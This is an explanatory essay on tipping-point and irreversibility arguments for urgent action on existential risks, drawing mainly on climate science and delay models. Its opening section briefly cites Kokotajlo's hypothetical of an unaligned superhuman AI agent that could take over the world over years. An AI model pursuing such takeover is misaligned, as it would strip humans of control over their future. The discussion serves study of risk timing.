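# Tipping-point and irreversibility arguments for urgent action on existential risks

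## The argument and the terms it uses

The tipping-point argument for urgent action is that past a certain point people can no longer change an outcome, so acting late has the same result as not acting. Climate scientists and campaigners have used it for two decades, and people worried about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use it too. The argument is strongest for existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

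The NASA climate scientist James Hansen (2005) gave a well-known climate version of the argument in a December 2005 talk in San Francisco, *Is There Still Time to Avoid ‘Dangerous Anthropogenic Interference’ with Global Climate?* He argued that the climate was close to a tipping point but had not passed it. If carbon dioxide emissions kept growing at about 2% a year, he expected another 2 or 3°C of warming this century, enough to eventually melt most of the ice on Greenland and West Antarctica and raise the sea by about 25 metres. Although the ice would take centuries to melt, he saw a need for urgent action because the carbon-emitting infrastructure that the world might build within a decade would make it impractical to keep further warming under 1°C.

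Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, imagines a developer that has an AI agent with superhuman abilities and keeps it contained, but nobody knows how to align it, or make it pursue the goals its makers intend. Rivals will soon build and release their own agents, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. The AI systems might need years to take over the world, but the people trying to prevent it have already lost their chance.

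In both examples, the last moment when action can help comes well before the harm, so anyone who waits until the harm is visible will act too late.

### Five premises

Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. A threshold exists: there is a level of some driver, such as warming or AI capability, beyond which a system changes its course.
2. Crossing the threshold is irreversible.
3. Action before the crossing would work.
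4. Action after the crossing achieves little.
5. The threshold is near compared with the lead time of action, which is the time between starting a protective measure and its taking effect.

Some systems can tip, but not at any single level of warming. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) point out in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* that in some climate models the Atlantic overturning circulation, a large system of ocean currents, collapses in one run and survives in another, even though greenhouse gases follow the same path in both.

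The premise that early action would work gets less attention than it deserves. If nothing people do beforehand can prevent the tipping point from being crossed, hurrying to prevent it is pointless, and the effort should go into preparing for the consequences.

Irreversibility and the futility of late action are separate premises. Once an ice sheet is gone, it will not return on any timescale that people plan for, but cutting emissions after it has begun to go would still protect other things that further warming threatens. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2006), in *Runaway tipping points of no return*, warned against picturing a single point at which the climate tips. He thought the picture led people to believe, wrongly, either that nothing will happen until the point arrives or that nothing will help once it has. He preferred to think of many thresholds, at scales from the smallest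 ecosystem to the whole planet. If he is right about that, late climate action is worse than early action but still much better than none.

Urgency depends on how long protection takes to build as well as how near the threshold is. A threshold forty years away can be more urgent than one five years away if protection against the first takes thirty-nine years to build and protection against the second takes a month. Newspapers in 2006 widely quoted Hansen as giving the world ten years, and Gavin Schmidt read that figure as a claim about lead time, not a prediction that a huge irreversible change would strike in 2016. Infrastructure, the carbon cycle and the climate all respond slowly, and about 0.5°C of further warming was already on its way and very hard to avoid. Serious efforts to change the trend therefore had to start within the decade to keep eventual warming below the level Hansen thought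 dangerous.

### Thresholds, tipping points and points of no return

Threshold is the broadest of these terms. *Appendix 1 Glossary* (Abrams, Lenton and colleagues, 2023), part of a large survey of tipping-point research, defines it as the level at which a physical effect begins, and adds that only a small proportion of thresholds are tipping points. A sea wall, for example, has a threshold because water comes over the top when it rises higher than the wall's design allows. But the wall works again when the tide falls, and the flood doesn't make the next tide higher.

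A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system's own feedbacks reorganise it, often abruptly or irreversibly. A feedback is a loop in which a change leads to further change, and an amplifying feedback pushes in the same direction as the original change. For example, the surface of the Greenland ice sheet is high up, where the air is cold. Serious melting would lower the surface into warmer air, which would melt more ice and lower the surface further.

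An amplifying feedback does not make a tipping point on its own, and the arithmetic is short. Let an initial change D cause a further change rD, which causes r²D in turn, and so on. The total is

D + rD + r²D + r³D + …

If r is between 0 and 1, the sum settles at D/(1 − r), so a feedback of r = 0.5 doubles the original change. If r is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit. Gavin Schmidt uses this series to distinguish feedback from runaway change. He puts r below 1 for the Earth's climate as a whole, so the climate has many amplifying feedbacks but does not run away.

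Definitions of "tipping point" differ on more than the role of feedbacks. The Sixth Assessment Report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, describes a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, "often abruptly and/or irreversibly". The *tipping point* entry in the glossary of IPBES, the corresponding body for biodiversity, keeps a stricter IPCC wording from 2019, under which the system does not return even if the drivers of the change abate. *climate change and tipping points*, a briefing from Australia's ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes, emphasises that the change is "much faster than the climate trend that is forcing the change". A reader cannot tell from the phrase alone whether a writer means that a change is abrupt, amplifies itself, or is irreversible.

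A real system can have some of these properties without the others. Ice-sheet loss amplifies itself and is irreversible, but it is not abrupt on human timescales, as Kopp and colleagues note. IPCC's *Annex VII* (2021), the glossary of the Sixth Assessment Report, limits abrupt climate change to changes that take place over a few decades or less, so ice-sheet loss would not qualify. The loss of Arctic summer sea ice was the first climate tipping point proposed in the scientific literature. It now seems neither to amplify itself nor to be irreversible, since the area of ice shrinks roughly in proportion to the warming influence on it.

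Whether a change is abrupt, self-amplifying or irreversible matters when deciding how fast to act. An abrupt change leaves little time to adapt, but people may be able to repair the damage afterwards. A self-amplifying change may continue even after its original cause is removed. An irreversible change can be so slow that the generation that makes it unavoidable sees little of it, which is roughly what Hansen feared would happen with the ice sheets.

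Irreversible itself needs a period attached. The useful sense is "not undoable within a stated period at a bearable cost", and the period varies enormously, as the examples that Gavin Schmidt gave in 2006 make plain:

| What changes | Time needed to reverse it |
|---|---|
| Aerosol particles in the air | A few weeks after emissions change |
| Arctic summer sea ice | About a decade, in a cooling world |
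| Atlantic overturning, after a small disturbance | A few decades |
| Carbon dioxide concentration | Very unlikely to reach pre-industrial levels within a few hundred years |
| Greenland ice sheet, once gone | Unlikely to regrow even in the climate of 2006 |

Much of Greenland's snow falls there only because a large ice sheet is already in place, so returning the temperature to its old value would not bring the ice back. The climate would have to become colder than it was when the ice began to shrink. This is called hysteresis, meaning that a system recovers only if the driver retreats well past the level at which the system tipped.

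Hansen, Sato and colleagues (2008), in *Target Atmospheric CO2*, distinguished the tipping point from the point of no return, though people often treat the two terms as synonyms. Their "tipping level" is the amount of climate forcing (the push on the planet's energy balance) that will bring about a given consequence if it lasts long enough. Their "point of no return" is a state of the climate beyond which the consequence follows even if the forcing falls again. Because oceans and ice sheets respond slowly, the world can exceed the tipping level for a while and still come back, which is known as overshoot. They thought that after centuries above the level, the world would be unlikely to recover without dramatic effects such as the break-up of ice sheets.

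The last chance to act can come after a threshold is crossed. It can also come long before, as in Hansen's talk, where a decade of construction would commit the world to warming that had not yet been measured. The point of no return is the last date on which action can still prevent the outcome. A call for urgency has to estimate this date, and Kokotajlo wants forecasters of AI takeover to estimate it too.

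### From neighbourhoods to ice sheets

The phrase "tipping point" began in the study of American cities. The political scientist Morton Grodzins, in the 1950s, and later the economist Thomas Schelling described neighbourhoods that "tipped" from overwhelmingly white to overwhelmingly Black as white residents left once the non-white share passed some threshold. Later evidence has put that model in dispute.

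Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *The Tipping Point* (2000) brought the idea to a mass readership and changed it by taking epidemics as the model. Gladwell argued that ideas, products and behaviour spread like viruses, and that a slight push in the right place can set off a sudden, self-sustaining change. Russill and Nyssa (2009), in *The tipping point trend in climate change communication*, searched for scientific articles on "global climate change" from 1993 to 2003 and found no reference to tipping points in any of the 929 results. Hansen had tried "slippery slope", "Faustian bargain" and "time bomb" before he settled on tipping points for his 2005 talk. In the same year, according to Making Science Public's *Tipping point* (2022), an American Meteorological Society article discussed whether thinning Arctic sea ice had already passed a tipping point.

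By January 2006 the warnings were on the front page of *The Washington Post*. In 2007 the climate scientists Tim Lenton and Hans Joachim Schellnhuber published a commentary that used the term in both its physical and social senses, arguing that climate policy had to tip the economy towards low carbon to keep the climate from tipping. Hansen also used both senses when he told regulators in Iowa that one coal plant's emissions might help push an ice sheet past its tipping point, and that refusing the plant might help tip public policy. These writers chose the term partly to move people to act, but Kopp and colleagues think this has backfired. The term also carried over from Gladwell an expectation of sudden change, which fits epidemics far better than ice sheets.

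### Why existential risk turns on irreversibility

In climate policy, irreversibility is a matter of degree and many of the losses at issue are partial, but the definition of existential risk includes the impossibility of recovery. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly, and separated disasters that humanity could endure from those it could not. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom counts a Nazi-style regime that ruled the world for a decade as horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover.

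Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) lists three ways to fail this test besides extinction. Humanity might survive but never reach technological maturity, meaning close to the greatest productive power and control over nature that it could feasibly attain. It might reach maturity in a form that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", where irremediably means that nobody could feasibly fix it later. Or it might reach maturity without such flaws and then permanently ruin its prospects. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines existential risks as those that threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Besides extinction, Ord includes a collapse of civilisation with no recovery and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form.

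Bostrom quotes a comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit that shows how much the word "unrecoverable" matters to the argument. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much larger, because the descendants of the first war's survivors could still have the rest of human history, perhaps a billion years.

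Societies have learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters largely by suffering them, limiting the damage and changing their habits. The case for urgency is that this method cannot work for existential risks. Bostrom argues that they leave no opportunity to learn from the error, and Ord likewise asks for foresight in place of trial and error, because these risks "allow no second chances".

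People cannot learn from an existential catastrophe, but they can learn from smaller disasters and near misses. Bostrom accepts that small meteor impacts help to estimate the chance of a large one, though he thinks most of the serious risks have no such precedent. Ord describes how the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962. The political officer agreed, and only the refusal of Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla commander, who happened to be aboard, prevented the launch. People can learn something from such an episode about how a war might start, though it gives them no practice in recovering from one.

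An existential catastrophe is irreversible by definition, so the argument for urgency does not need to prove that premise. It still needs separate evidence about whether a threshold lies on the way to the catastrophe, how far off that threshold is, and whether the proposed measures would help.

Except in the case of extinction, the claim that a particular event would be irreversible needs support, even if existential catastrophes are irreversible by definition. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) imagines a global dictatorship that is very likely to last until humanity dies out but has about a 1% chance of falling. She thinks it should still count as an existential catastrophe, although recovery remains possible, because it moves so much probability from very good futures to very bad ones. She adds that people living just after such a takeover could not know for certain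 whether it was permanent. Anyone who calls a future event irreversible is making a forecast and should give a probability.

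## When delay amounts to failure: a model with numbers

The climate writer Bill McKibben argued in *Winning Slowly Is the Same as Losing* (2017) that if people do not win very quickly on climate change, they will never win. A small model helps work out when slow success has the same result as failure. All its numbers are invented.

Let T be the date of the point of no return, in years from now. Somebody starts a protective measure at time t, and the measure has a lead time of L years. It succeeds if it takes effect before T, so

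chance of success = P(T > t + L)

To begin with, suppose that success saves everything at stake and failure saves nothing.

T can be later than the date on which a system starts to tip. *Time Dependent Saddle Node Bifurcation* (2016), a mathematical study of tipping in systems whose surroundings keep changing, separates the point of no return from an earlier "breaking time", when conditions can no longer support the old stable state. People who mistake the breaking time for T will give up too soon. In one of the paper's examples, repeated dilution makes a population crash, but the population can still be saved until the last of it has died.

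### A known date

Suppose everyone knows that T is year 10 and L is 5. Starting before year 5 always works, and starting later never does. All five premises of the tipping-point argument hold, and this is the only version of the model in which delay is strictly the same as failure.

Even here, the first few years of delay do no harm. Someone who starts in year 4 does exactly as well as someone who starts today, while someone who starts in year 6 loses everything. A known date is a reason to start by that date, so people who want action today need another reason, such as doubt about whether L is really 5.

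Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019), in *Climate tipping points*, proposed a formula with a similar cliff in it. They defined an emergency as

E = p × D × τ / T

where p is the probability of a bad outcome, D is the damage, τ is the time people need to react, and T is the time left to intervene. If τ/T is greater than 1, they wrote, "we have lost control". They thought that the time left to prevent tipping might already have shrunk towards zero, while reaching net zero emissions would take at least 30 years. But "might" matters a great deal in that sentence. Someone who doesn't know T can only give a probability that the ratio is above 1, and the cliff then changes shape.

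### An unknown date

Now let T be equally likely to fall anywhere in the next 20 years, with L still 5. A measure started at time t succeeds with probability (15 − t)/20. Starting now works 75% of the time. Because T is uncertain, delay lowers that chance gradually, by 5 percentage points a year, rather than all at once. A ten-year delay leaves 25%, and a 15-year delay leaves zero. This version relaxes the fifth premise, because the threshold may or may not be near compared with the lead time.

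Waiting a year lowers the chance of success by the probability that T falls in the year lost to the delay. For someone deciding today, that is the year between year 5 and year 6. How fast the chance of success falls with delay therefore depends on how much people know about T. If they knew that T would fall between year 9 and year 11, the chance of success would stay at 100% for any start up to year 4 and then drop by 50 percentage points a year.

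There is still a sharp cutoff at a single, unknown time T, so a late starter will either save everything or lose everything. The 25% chance of success for a ten-year delay is an estimate made today. Someone who reached year 10 and could tell that T had not yet passed would put the chance at 50%, but T has an even chance of having passed by then.

In climate science, T is hard to know because the systems involved are nonlinear, which makes points of no return inherently difficult to define (Hansen et al., 2008). Tipping levels are easier to assess because the Earth's past climates show where a given forcing eventually leads.

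Some economists handle this uncertainty with a hazard rate, the chance per year that a tipping point is triggered if it hasn't been already. *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (2015) averages published probabilities for several parts of the climate system and converts the result into an annual figure. If H is the hazard added up over a century, the chance of getting through the century without tipping is exp(−H). A 50% chance of tipping within the century gives an H of about 0.69, or 0.7% a year if the hazard is constant. If the trigger is the point of no return and the lead time is still five years, a measure started now succeeds about 97% of the time, against 90% for one started in ten years. On these assumptions, even with a 50% chance of tipping within the century, a year's delay lowers the chance of success by less than one percentage point.

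Climate targets provide a slope with real numbers. Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *The point of no return for climate action*, asked how late the world could start cutting emissions and still keep warming in 2100 below a target. They built a simple model of carbon dioxide and temperature, with random terms fitted to the spread of results from large climate models. They then varied the starting year and how fast the share of renewable energy grows. For a limit of 2°C, without technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air, they found these points of no return:

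| Required chance of staying below 2°C | Renewable share grows 2 points a year | Renewable share grows 5 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2022 | 2032 |
| 90% | 2026 | 2036 |
| 67% | 2035 | 2045 |
| 50% | 2040 | 2050 |

Without its random terms, the model gives a single point of no return for the slower policy, 2038. Including them makes the date depend on how much risk policymakers will accept, and it differs by 18 years between the top and bottom rows. Aengenheyster and colleagues contrast their method with a 2013 calculation by the climate scientist Thomas Stocker, which did not include this uncertainty. Stocker found that, with emission cuts of 5% a year, the 2°C target would become unachievable after 2017.

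The faster policy makes every deadline ten years later, much as a shorter lead time would. T therefore depends partly on what people are able and willing to do, and a date quoted without the policy it assumes means little. For a strict target, a long delay can also be nearly the same as never acting. If the world waits until 2040 to begin the slower policy, it has a 47% chance of staying below 2°C but only a 2% chance of staying below 1.5°C.

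Ord applies the same calculation to a personal decision in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay about planning when nobody knows how soon AI will transform the world. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, and that there is about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI arriving within that time. Before doing this calculation, Ord had thought there was no time to write another book. But a one-in-five chance of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth, and many projects are still worth doing at 80% of their value.

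### Rescue after the threshold

So far a late measure has saved nothing. Suppose instead that action can still save 40% of the value after the threshold, which relaxes the fourth premise. If p is the chance of acting in time, the expected value is

p + 0.4 × (1 − p)

This gives a value of 0.85 for starting now and 0.55 for starting after ten years. Each year of delay lowers the value by 0.03 instead of 0.05, and the value never falls below 0.40, however late the start.

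Ice sheets are a good example of partial rescue. Lenton and colleagues thought the world might already have committed future generations to about 10 metres of sea-level rise, but that people still had some control over its speed, which matters a lot for coastal cities. The melting could take 10,000 years if warming stays at 1.5°C and less than 1,000 years if it goes above 2°C.

*AIRCC-Clim* (2021), which introduces a software tool for regional climate projections, models a scenario in which deep emission cuts start ten years late. North and South Africa, South America, the Middle East and Central Asia then pass 2.5°C of warming around 2060, whereas they stay below it all century if the cuts start on time. The late cuts still give some of the worst-affected regions about two more decades to adapt to 2.5°C than they would have under a scenario often used to represent countries' existing commitments.

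A 2023 opinion piece published by the American Physical Society compares climate change to a dangerous highway, on which drivers should take the earliest exit they can, rather than to a cliff at 1.5°C or any other level of warming. On the highway, damage grows gradually with delay, so acting a bit earlier is certain to help. If there is a cliff but its date is uncertain, the expected loss also grows gradually with delay, but acting a bit earlier usually makes no difference and occasionally prevents the entire loss.

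Holding the share that can still be saved at 40% makes delay look less harmful than it would if that share shrank over time. If it shrank by 2 percentage points for every year of waiting, a ten-year delay would leave 0.40 instead of 0.55. With human extinction, nothing can be saved, so the slope is as steep as it was without rescue.

### Learning while waiting

The third premise, that action before the crossing would work, hides another assumption, which is that the measure works equally well whenever it starts. Suppose instead that the measure is 50% effective today and gains 5 points for every year that people spend improving it before they start. With no rescue, the expected value of starting at time t is

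(0.50 + 0.05t) × (0.75 − 0.05t)

| Start | Effectiveness | Chance of being in time | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 75% | 0.375 |
| After 2.5 years | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.39 |
| After 5 years | 75% | 50% | 0.375 |
| After 10 years | 100% | 25% | 0.25 |

The best time to start is two to three years from now, so a threshold does not by itself favour acting at once. Waiting helps as long as effectiveness grows by a larger proportion than the chance of being in time shrinks. In the first year, effectiveness grows by a tenth (from 50 to 55 points), while the chance of being in time shrinks by a fifteenth (from 75 to 70 points). If effectiveness grew by only 3 points a year, starting now would be best.

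The gain from waiting is small, and it depends on the start fixing the quality of the measure for good. People who can begin with the 50% version and improve it as they go have no reason to wait, and neither do people who learn mainly by doing. What they learn must also arrive in time to use. On AI, Ord argues in the Forethought essay that uncertainty about dates will probably last until the events are upon us, when only the bluntest responses remain. (Learning whether a measure is needed at all has a value of its own, which economists call quasi-option value.)

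In a 2014 essay on the timing of work against existential risk, Ord called the advantage of waiting "nearsightedness". The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see which work will help, and specific research done too early could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. Other work benefits from an early start. An hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of work later, and changing course helps more the sooner it happens. Some research also has to be done in sequence, so L has a minimum that extra staff cannot lower. People might therefore delay specialised research for some years while hurrying to recruit and train the researchers.

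Uncertainty about T is a further reason to work early, which Cotton-Barratt (2015) modelled in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. If T comes early, few people will have had time to work on the problem, so each extra hour counts for more. Cotton-Barratt assumed that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the total work on it, so after x units of work, the value of one more unit is proportional to 1/x.

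Cotton-Barratt applied this to safety work for human-level AI, comparing arrival within 20 years with arrival in 20 to 70 years. The estimates came from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. By their median guesses, the early case was 0.22 times as likely as the late one, but work done today would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and the late case would attract ten times as much work in total. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.3, so extra work on the early case, though less likely, was worth about three times as much as extra work on the late one.

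A second version of the model, in which work today attracts more work later, gave 0.66, which favoured the late case. Both versions are crude, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledged, and the individual guesses differed enough to reverse the answer. Both versions still show that the most probable date for T is, on its own, a poor guide to where effort should go.

### The fatalism problem

Warnings that a threshold is close are meant to make people act. The same warnings, taken far enough, imply that action is pointless. Keep the five-year lead time, go back to a fully effective measure with no rescue, and bring T closer:

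| T falls somewhere in the next | Success if started now | Cost of waiting one year |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 87.5% | 2.5 points |
| 20 years | 75% | 5 points |
| 10 years | 50% | 10 points |
| 6 years | 17% | 17 points |
| 5 years | 0% | 0 points |

As T gets closer, a year's delay does more harm and immediate action achieves less. In the last row, the harm from delay and the benefit of immediate action are both zero, because the measure cannot take effect in time.

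T may also have passed unnoticed, although people who make the tipping-point argument assume it lies ahead. Let q be the probability that it has passed, and suppose that otherwise it is equally likely to come at any time in the next 20 years. Starting now then succeeds with probability 0.75 × (1 − q), which is 37.5% if q is one half and 7.5% if q is nine tenths. If the measure costs a fifth of what is at stake, it is worth taking only if q is below about 73%.

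The formula from Lenton and colleagues works poorly here because E keeps rising as the time left shrinks. A ratio of 2 therefore counts as twice the emergency of a ratio of 1, even though prevention comes too late in both cases. Their case for acting after control is lost has to rest on slowing the damage, and they do make that argument.

The case for fatalism is much weaker if partial rescue is possible. If action can still save 40% after the threshold, its value is about 0.45 when q is 0.9 and 0.40 when q is 1.

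Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, reach a similar conclusion in a more general model. A planner controls some quantity, such as the number of people infected in a pandemic. If the number passes an unknown level, it triggers a catastrophe, such as the collapse of the health system. The catastrophe comes only after a random delay, so the planner never knows whether past infections have already triggered it. They call the probability that it has already been triggered "the legacy of the past", which is the same as q. They point out that many earlier models assumed either that the catastrophe was bound to happen or that it had certainly been avoided so far.

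Liski and Salanié find two kinds of best policy. If reducing infections would do little to soften the collapse relative to the economic cost, a higher legacy makes the planner less cautious. The collapse is probably coming, so the planner takes the benefits of economic activity while they last. They call this fatalism, and it is rational in these conditions. If fewer infections would make the collapse much less harmful, a higher legacy makes the planner more cautious, and the planner imposes a strict early lockdown and relaxes it later if no collapse comes. The same alarming estimate of q can therefore justify doing less or doing more, depending on how much late action can save.

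*Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) models a case where rescue is impossible. Passing an unknown tipping point raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe that ends all further benefits, and nothing people do afterwards can lower that chance. As the decision-maker becomes almost sure that the tipping point has passed, their caution fades and eventually disappears. Until then, though, each year without a catastrophe makes it more likely that the tipping point still lies ahead and that caution is still worthwhile.

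How much quiet years lower q depends on how quickly a catastrophe follows its trigger. Suppose q is 50% and a triggered catastrophe arrives at a rate of 10% a year. Ten quiet years, with nobody taking new risks, lower q to about 27%. If the rate is 1% a year, as it might be for something as slow as an ice sheet, they lower q only to about 48%.

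## What climate science shows about thresholds and their reversal

Climate scientists have spent about two decades trying to find real values for the kind of numbers that the model above invents. Behind much of their work is a short equation for a system that can tip:

dx/dt = x − x³ + p

Here x is the state of the system, such as the strength of an ocean current, p is the driver that pushes on it, and dx/dt is the speed at which x changes. The system is at rest when the right-hand side equals zero. The units are arbitrary.

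When p is 0, the system can rest at x = −1 or x = 1. In theory it could also balance at x = 0, but any disturbance would send it towards one of the other two states, so 0 is the boundary between them. If the system starts at −1 and p slowly rises, the lower resting state moves up and the boundary moves down until they meet at about x = −0.58, when p reaches about 0.385. Once p passes that value, the lower state no longer exists, and x climbs to the upper state, at about 1.15, even if p rises no further.

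Lowering p to 0.38 makes the lower state exist again, but the system stays near the upper state because x has settled far from the lower one. It returns only when p falls below about −0.385, where the upper state disappears. In this simplest form of hysteresis, raising p from 0 to 0.385 tips the system, but reversing the change requires lowering p by 0.77.

Mathematicians call the disappearance of a resting state a saddle-node (or fold) bifurcation. *Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) describes two other ways a system can tip. Random fluctuations can push it over the boundary while its old resting state still exists. The driver can also change so fast that the system falls behind its moving resting state and ends up on the wrong side of the boundary. In either case, the system can tip at a level of p that would have been safe with smaller fluctuations or a slower change in the driver.

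The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) is the best-studied candidate for this behaviour. It carries warm, salty surface water north, where the water cools, becomes denser and sinks. The salt helps the water sink, so a weaker current brings less salt and weakens further. Fresh water from rain or melting ice corresponds to p. *Asymmetry of AMOC Hysteresis in a State-of-the-Art Global Climate Model* (2023) describes a simulation of 4,400 model years in which researchers slowly changed the flow of fresh water into the North Atlantic until the circulation collapsed and then recovered. The freshwater flows at the two turning points differed by about 0.4 sverdrups (a sverdrup, or Sv, is a million cubic metres per second). Recovery was about six times faster than collapse, mainly because of sea ice, an asymmetry that the symmetrical equation lacks. van Westen, Vanderborght and Dijkstra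 (2025), in *A Saddle-Node Bifurcation may be Causing the AMOC Collapse*, nevertheless argue that the saddle-node picture holds for a collapse in the same climate model.

### Estimates of the thresholds

In 2022 Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues, in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, reassessed every part of the climate system that scientists had proposed as able to tip. They combined evidence from past climates, observations and models with their own judgement, and kept sixteen. Eight of them show how much the estimates vary:

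| What would change | Best estimate of threshold | Range | Time the change would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-latitude coral reefs die off | 1.5°C | 1.0–2.0°C | About 10 years |
| Greenland ice sheet collapses | 1.5°C | 0.8–3.0°C | 10,000 years (1,000–15,000) |
| West Antarctic ice sheet collapses | 1.5°C | 1.0–3.0°C | 2,000 years (500–13,000) |
| Northern permafrost thaws abruptly | 1.5°C | 1.0–2.3°C | 200 years (100–300) |
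| Deep mixing stops in the Labrador and Irminger Seas | 1.8°C | 1.1–3.8°C | 10 years (5–50) |
| Amazon rainforest dies back | 3.5°C | 2.0–6.0°C | 100 years (50–200) |
| AMOC collapses | 4.0°C | 1.4–8.0°C | 50 years (15–300) |
| East Antarctic ice sheet collapses | 7.5°C | 5.0–10.0°C | At least 10,000 years |

The temperatures are given as global warming above the pre-industrial level. Warming was about 1.1°C when the paper appeared, already within five of the sixteen ranges. By 2025 it had reached about 1.4°C, the lower end of the ranges for the AMOC and the southern edge of the boreal forest. Several best estimates coincide with the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C limit, but that limit is a policy target, and nothing physical happens at exactly that temperature.

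The ranges leave out disagreement about whether a threshold exists at all. For Greenland, three modelling studies put the threshold at about 1.5, 1.6 and 2.7°C of warming. A fourth found no threshold for collapse, although some of the ice loss it simulated was irreversible. The same research found that the ice sheet grows to its full extent only when warming is below about 0.3 to 0.5°C, but can survive above that level once formed, an effect known as hysteresis.

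More research has not always narrowed the estimates. A first list from 2008 put both the West Antarctic and AMOC thresholds at 3.5–5.5°C. Armstrong McKay and colleagues later lowered the West Antarctic range to 1–3°C and widened the AMOC range to 1.4–8°C. After fourteen years of study, scientists were less sure where the AMOC threshold lies, which matters to anyone who would delay action in the hope of finding out.

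Some thresholds depend on more than temperature. The Amazon forest recycles about a third of its basin's rainfall, so felling trees dries out those that remain. The 3.5°C estimate excludes deforestation, which probably lowers the threshold. Global Tipping Points, a 2025 report by 160 authors, concluded that warming and deforestation together put the forest at risk of widespread dieback below 2°C. For vegetation more broadly, *State transitions in land-vegetation systems emerge at Paris Agreement warming levels* (2026) reports shifts in current climate models within the temperature range governments have agreed to aim for.

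### Corals and ice sheets

The 2025 report found that warm-water coral reefs are already crossing their tipping point, and it lowered the central estimate of that threshold to about 1.2°C of global warming. When the water gets too hot, corals expel the algae that feed them, and many then die. The report described the current dieback as unprecedented.

Some reef scientists disputed the finding. Peter Mumby of the University of Queensland accepted that reefs were declining, but pointed to emerging evidence that corals can adapt and that some reefs might remain viable at 2°C. The dispute is partly about what a tipping point means for reefs scattered around the world. Bleaching is a local process, but Armstrong McKay and colleagues count reefs as one tipping element because hot water can bleach corals across about a thousand kilometres at nearly the same time. A single global threshold therefore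 summarises many local ones, and some reefs will die before it is reached and others after. Armstrong McKay and colleagues also thought that corals might adapt if warming were slower.

Even according to Global Tipping Points, it is not too late to act. The report recommends reducing overfishing and nutrient pollution to make reefs more resilient, and says that warming must eventually fall back towards 1°C to prevent their permanent loss. The damage is fast, so each hot year leaves fewer reefs to save, but late action can still save some.

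Ice sheets have a low threshold and collapse very slowly. Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on rock that is below sea level and in places slopes down inland. As the ice retreats down such a slope, its edge reaches thicker ice, which flows out faster and causes more retreat. In 2022 the line where Thwaites glacier begins to float was about 30 km from an underwater ridge and retreating at about 1 km a year. Armstrong McKay and colleagues thought the glacier's eventual collapse might already be inevitable, and that losing it might destabilise much of the ice sheet.

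West Antarctica's point of no return could be decades away or already past, but the full rise in sea level is at least centuries away. The ice sheet's collapse would take about 500 years at its fastest, and late action could still slow it.

### Does the AMOC have a threshold?

The AMOC range of 1.4 to 8.0°C is wide because it rests on a few simulated collapses. The circulation collapsed at 1.4–1.9°C in three runs of one model and at 2.2–2.5°C in two runs of another. In other models of the same generation, it declined only gradually. The IPCC judged that climate models in general make the AMOC too stable, and most leave out meltwater from Greenland.

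The Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) may have no single threshold for shutting down. In *AMOC Stability in GISS-E2-1-G*, Romanou, Rind and colleagues (2022) ran a NASA climate model ten times with the same middling path of greenhouse gas emissions. After 400 years, the circulation had shut down in two runs and continued in the other eight. The difference came from chance variations in the movement and melting of sea ice in the Irminger Sea, east of Greenland's southern tip.

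Kopp and colleagues use this result to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Science could in principle discover a threshold that is fixed but unknown. If identical emissions sometimes cause a collapse and sometimes do not, no amount of research will reveal the level at which it happens. The best possible forecast for that emissions path in the NASA model would be something like "a 20% chance", and ten runs are too few to estimate that probability precisely.

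This changes the previous section's model of delay, in which knowing the date T exactly would have restored the cliff. For a system like the one Romanou and colleagues simulated, the gradual slope remains even for someone who knows all the physics, because the date depends on future weather.

*Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on whether warming tips the AMOC at all. Using a climate model that simulates the Greenland ice sheet, the team raised emissions so that the planet warmed by 0.2°C a decade until it had warmed by 10°C, then removed carbon dioxide to cool it. The AMOC started at about 17 Sv and lost roughly 1.6 Sv per degree of warming, falling to about 6 Sv at 7°C and 3 Sv at 10°C. As the planet cooled, the AMOC recovered in step with the temperature. Doubling or tripling the rate of emissions made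 almost no difference to its strength at a given temperature, which counts against tipping caused by fast warming.

Guo and colleagues distinguish a collapsed AMOC from one that has tipped. In these simulations the circulation fell below 6 Sv, which some scientists call a collapse, but it never jumped to a state it could not leave. The Greenland ice sheet, by contrast, lost more than a fifth of its mass by 6°C, kept shrinking after temperatures levelled off, and was still shrinking, though more slowly, while the planet cooled.

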